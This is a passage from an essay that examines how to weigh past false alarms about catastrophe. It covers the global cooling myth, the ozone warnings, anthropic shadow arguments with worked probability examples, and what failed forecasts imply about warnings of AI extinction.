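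The three men also sorted the papers themselves, for a paper meant to refute a myth. But they printed the whole list so that others could check it, and Peterson told Science News (*Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was*) that the result had surprised them. He said the sceptics had repeated their story so often that "we misremembered the tenor of the times". Even if all 20 neutral papers were counted as cooling papers, warming would still lead by 44 to 27. A blogger later used a different set of papers to argue that there had been a cooling consensus, but Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, replies that the blogger distorted the science of the period.

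Some of the quotations used as evidence for the story were cut short. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 National Science Board report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, leading into the next glacial age. In the report, the sentence continues "some 20,000 years from now". In the next sentence, the board called it possible, or even likely, that human interference had already put the climate on a different path.

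Global cooling can therefore be listed as something magazines exaggerated, but not as something scientists wrongly agreed about. It fits Landau-Taylor's account of popularisers who drop the caveats.

### Warnings that came true and warnings people heeded

The same search turned up a warning that proved right. In 1975 the geochemist Wallace Broecker asked in a paper's title whether the world was on the brink of a pronounced global warming, and answered yes. Temperatures have risen a great deal since then. People remember his paper as part of the history of climate science, and nobody compiling false alarms has a reason to include it.

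In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly every car would be using it before the public noticed. In 1950 studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. Both warnings proved right and are now part of the history of medicine and public health, so anyone who wants to know how often warnings come true has to look for them there.

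Other warnings look false because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. The feared worldwide loss of ozone never came, so someone who looks only at the outcome might count the warning as another false alarm.

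Writing in Palladium, Landau-Taylor lists these gases, along with smog and acid rain, as problems that the normal operation of industry solved. But he also notes that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology during the 1970s. Legislators passed those requirements partly because people had warned them about pollution, so these cases are poor evidence that warnings can be ignored.

An example shows how much the two gaps can matter. Suppose 30 out of 100 warnings concern real dangers. People act in time to prevent 20 of the 30, and the other 10 happen. Ninety of the catastrophes never came, so a compiler who looks only at outcomes will say 90% of the warnings were false, when the true figure is 70%. If the compiler also leaves out the 10 that happened, because they are now history, every warning on the list will look false.

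Forecasters can always claim that their warning prevented a disaster, even if the forecast was wrong. A reader can check this claim by asking whether anybody did enough to stop the danger, and whether there was evidence of the danger apart from the warning. The warning about the ozone layer passes both tests, because governments restricted the gases that were damaging it and scientists had already measured the hole.

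Ehrlich's famine forecast belongs in a collection of failed warnings. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s no matter what emergency programmes anyone began, so he can't claim that his readers prevented the famine. Besides, farmers in India and Pakistan had already begun planting high-yielding wheat before his book came out.

### Warnings that nobody could live to confirm

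A correct forecast of human extinction can never appear in a collection, because nobody would be left to compile one. This is an observation selection effect, which arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. It is more severe than the selection effect in the story of Diagoras, who could at least have asked on shore about the drowned sailors. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this point against Briggs, who had observed that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. The essay argues that people only ever discover that a doomsday preacher was wrong, so for all anyone knows such preachers may be very good at forecasting.

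The essay relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that the historical record makes people underestimate dangers that could have wiped them out. In its simplest model, P is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. The paper works through an example with P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1.

Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth, each with an even chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption that its people have one chance in ten of surviving. There will be about 1,000 eruptions, and people will survive 100 of them. Together with the 1,000 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 1,100 planets with people on them. Only 100 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who go by that record will put the chance at 9% when it was really 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

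(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If no one could survive an eruption, every planet with people on it would have a spotless record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and his co-authors call the region of history that nobody could have observed the "anthropic shadow".

Ćirković and colleagues had in mind natural hazards such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The problem is smaller when scientists have other evidence, for example from searching the sky for asteroids instead of counting old craters. They also say that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers people create themselves. So even if they are right, their correction can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear war or AI.

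### Why survival still counts as evidence

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the bias disappears once people take all their evidence into account. The model starts from a known chance of eruption and predicts what survivors will see, but real survivors know what they see and want to work out the chance. For them, the fact that life has lasted so long is evidence that eruptions are rare.

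Suppose that 1,000 dangerous planets each have an even chance of an eruption, and 1,000 quieter ones each have a one-in-five chance. As before, people have a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Quieter planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 800 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 20 |
| Eruption, people die out | 450 | 180 |

People who find no eruption in their past are on one of the 1,300 planets in the first row, so there is a 38% chance that theirs is dangerous. People who find one are on one of the 70 planets in the second row, and the chance is 71%. An astronomer who watches from a safe distance and can see the dead planets too would get the same figures. If the astronomer picks a planet at random and sees an eruption, the chance that the planet is dangerous is 500 out of 700, or 71%. Without an eruption, it is 38%. The survivors' estimates are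 therefore right without any correction for the dead planets.

Survivors on dangerous planets do see too few eruptions, but dangerous planets also have fewer survivors, and the two effects cancel. Thomas thinks his opponents considered only the first effect, a form of the base-rate mistake that Magnus and Callender found in arguments about scientific theories.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same case with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, and a player who doesn't know which is which picks one, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who plan to keep their gun for a second round have about a 50% chance of living through both rounds, while those who plan to swap have about one in 1,000. The choice would make no difference if survival were not evidence of which gun they held. One reader objected that a dead player can't observe anything,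 so the survivors' evidence needs different treatment, but later withdrew the argument.

Some disagreement remains. Thomas admits that his answer depends on a contested view of how people should reason about chance when the outcome affects how many people will exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the effect can return if people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planets' history, though it treats that choice as arbitrary. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the anthropic shadow but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, leaving at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

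For one extreme danger, the two sides reach similar conclusions. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoided relying on Earth's survival when they estimated how often some cosmic event destroys whole regions of space. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, whereas Earth formed rather late. They concluded with 95% confidence that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas uses Earth's survival and gets at least 4.5 billion years.

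If Thomas is right, as the table suggests, people may take some comfort from having survived, but how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a danger arose eighty years ago. If it had a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting this long, so survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1% a year the chance of surviving would be 45%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. Eighty safe years are therefore only weak evidence against a 0.1% annual risk, which would still give nearly a 10% chance of extinction over the next century. Adding more failed prophecies to the list doesn't change these figures, because they all cover the same eighty years. Survival is even weaker evidence about a danger that has existed for only a few years.

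### Disasters that leave witnesses

None of this affects disasters that leave plenty of people alive. If humanity is certain to survive an event, Q is 1 and the factor in the formula is also 1, so the record needs no correction. Even with a 90% chance of survival and P at 0.5, the error is only about 6%. After a war or an epidemic that kills millions, the survivors can still count the dead and check who predicted it.

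Researchers can compile a complete record of warnings about such disasters, as they can for other forecasts, if they also note which dangers people prevented. The same method would work for warnings that AI will cause a deadly accident or help criminals commit fraud. Forecasters who are often right about those harms have shown some understanding of AI, but their record is weaker evidence about extinction, which may come about in a different way.

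### Repeated false alarms

Scott Alexander has responded to the argument that the next warning about AI will come to nothing because earlier ones did. He imagines a patient taking increasing doses of an experimental drug. A friend warns that 100 milligrams might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is unharmed. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander's point is that when someone warns that an eventual danger might arrive now, and it doesn't, the warning is not a failed prediction.

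Whether the next dose is more dangerous than the last depends on how sure the friend was at the start that the drug was dangerous. Suppose there are ten doses of increasing size, and the friend thinks there is a 90% chance that at least one is lethal, with each equally likely to be the first lethal one. The first dose then has a 9% chance of killing the patient. After five safe doses, the chance for the sixth is 16%. After nine, the chance that the drug is harmless at all ten doses has risen from 10% to 53%, which gives the patient good reason to doubt that it is dangerous. But the patient has even better reason not to take the last dose, because the chance that it is lethal is now 47%.

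But if the friend initially saw only a 10% chance that any of the doses was lethal, the risk of the first dose is 1%, and the risk of the last, after nine safe ones, is still only 1.1%. Alexander's reply is therefore convincing only if there is a good separate reason to expect the danger eventually. There is one for drugs, because any substance is poisonous in a large enough dose, but whether there is one for AI is the point in dispute, as one of his critics complained. The comparison also assumes that the patient gains no resistance, whereas another reader thought that people would get better at handling dangerous AI systems by practising on weaker ones.

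How much false alarms should affect people's trust in whoever raised them depends on the probability that person gave. If the friend had said each time that there was a 90% chance the dose would kill, the probability of five safe doses in a row would have been one in 100,000, and the patient would be right to stop listening. If the friend had said 10%, the probability would have been 59%, and the friend's reputation should hardly suffer.

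Many warnings contain no figures. Landau-Taylor complains that the most careful intellectuals speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will exterminate humanity, makes a point of not giving dates. That protects Yudkowsky from some false alarms, but it also prevents him from building a record of correct dates. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gives median dates for AGI ranging from 2028 to 2032, which readers can check against what happens.

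Before anyone trusts the people who warn about AI less, they also need real examples of false alarms. One reader asked for a single person whose prediction of danger from AI had failed. A critic of Alexander admitted having assumed that such predictions existed, without knowing where to find them.

A false alarm counts mainly against the person who made it, just as Zitron's and Kurzweil's failed forecasts count mainly against them. According to Landau-Taylor, Ehrlich later helped organise the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. His mistake about famine is a fair reason to be wary of what he said about nuclear winter, but not of what other people say about AI.
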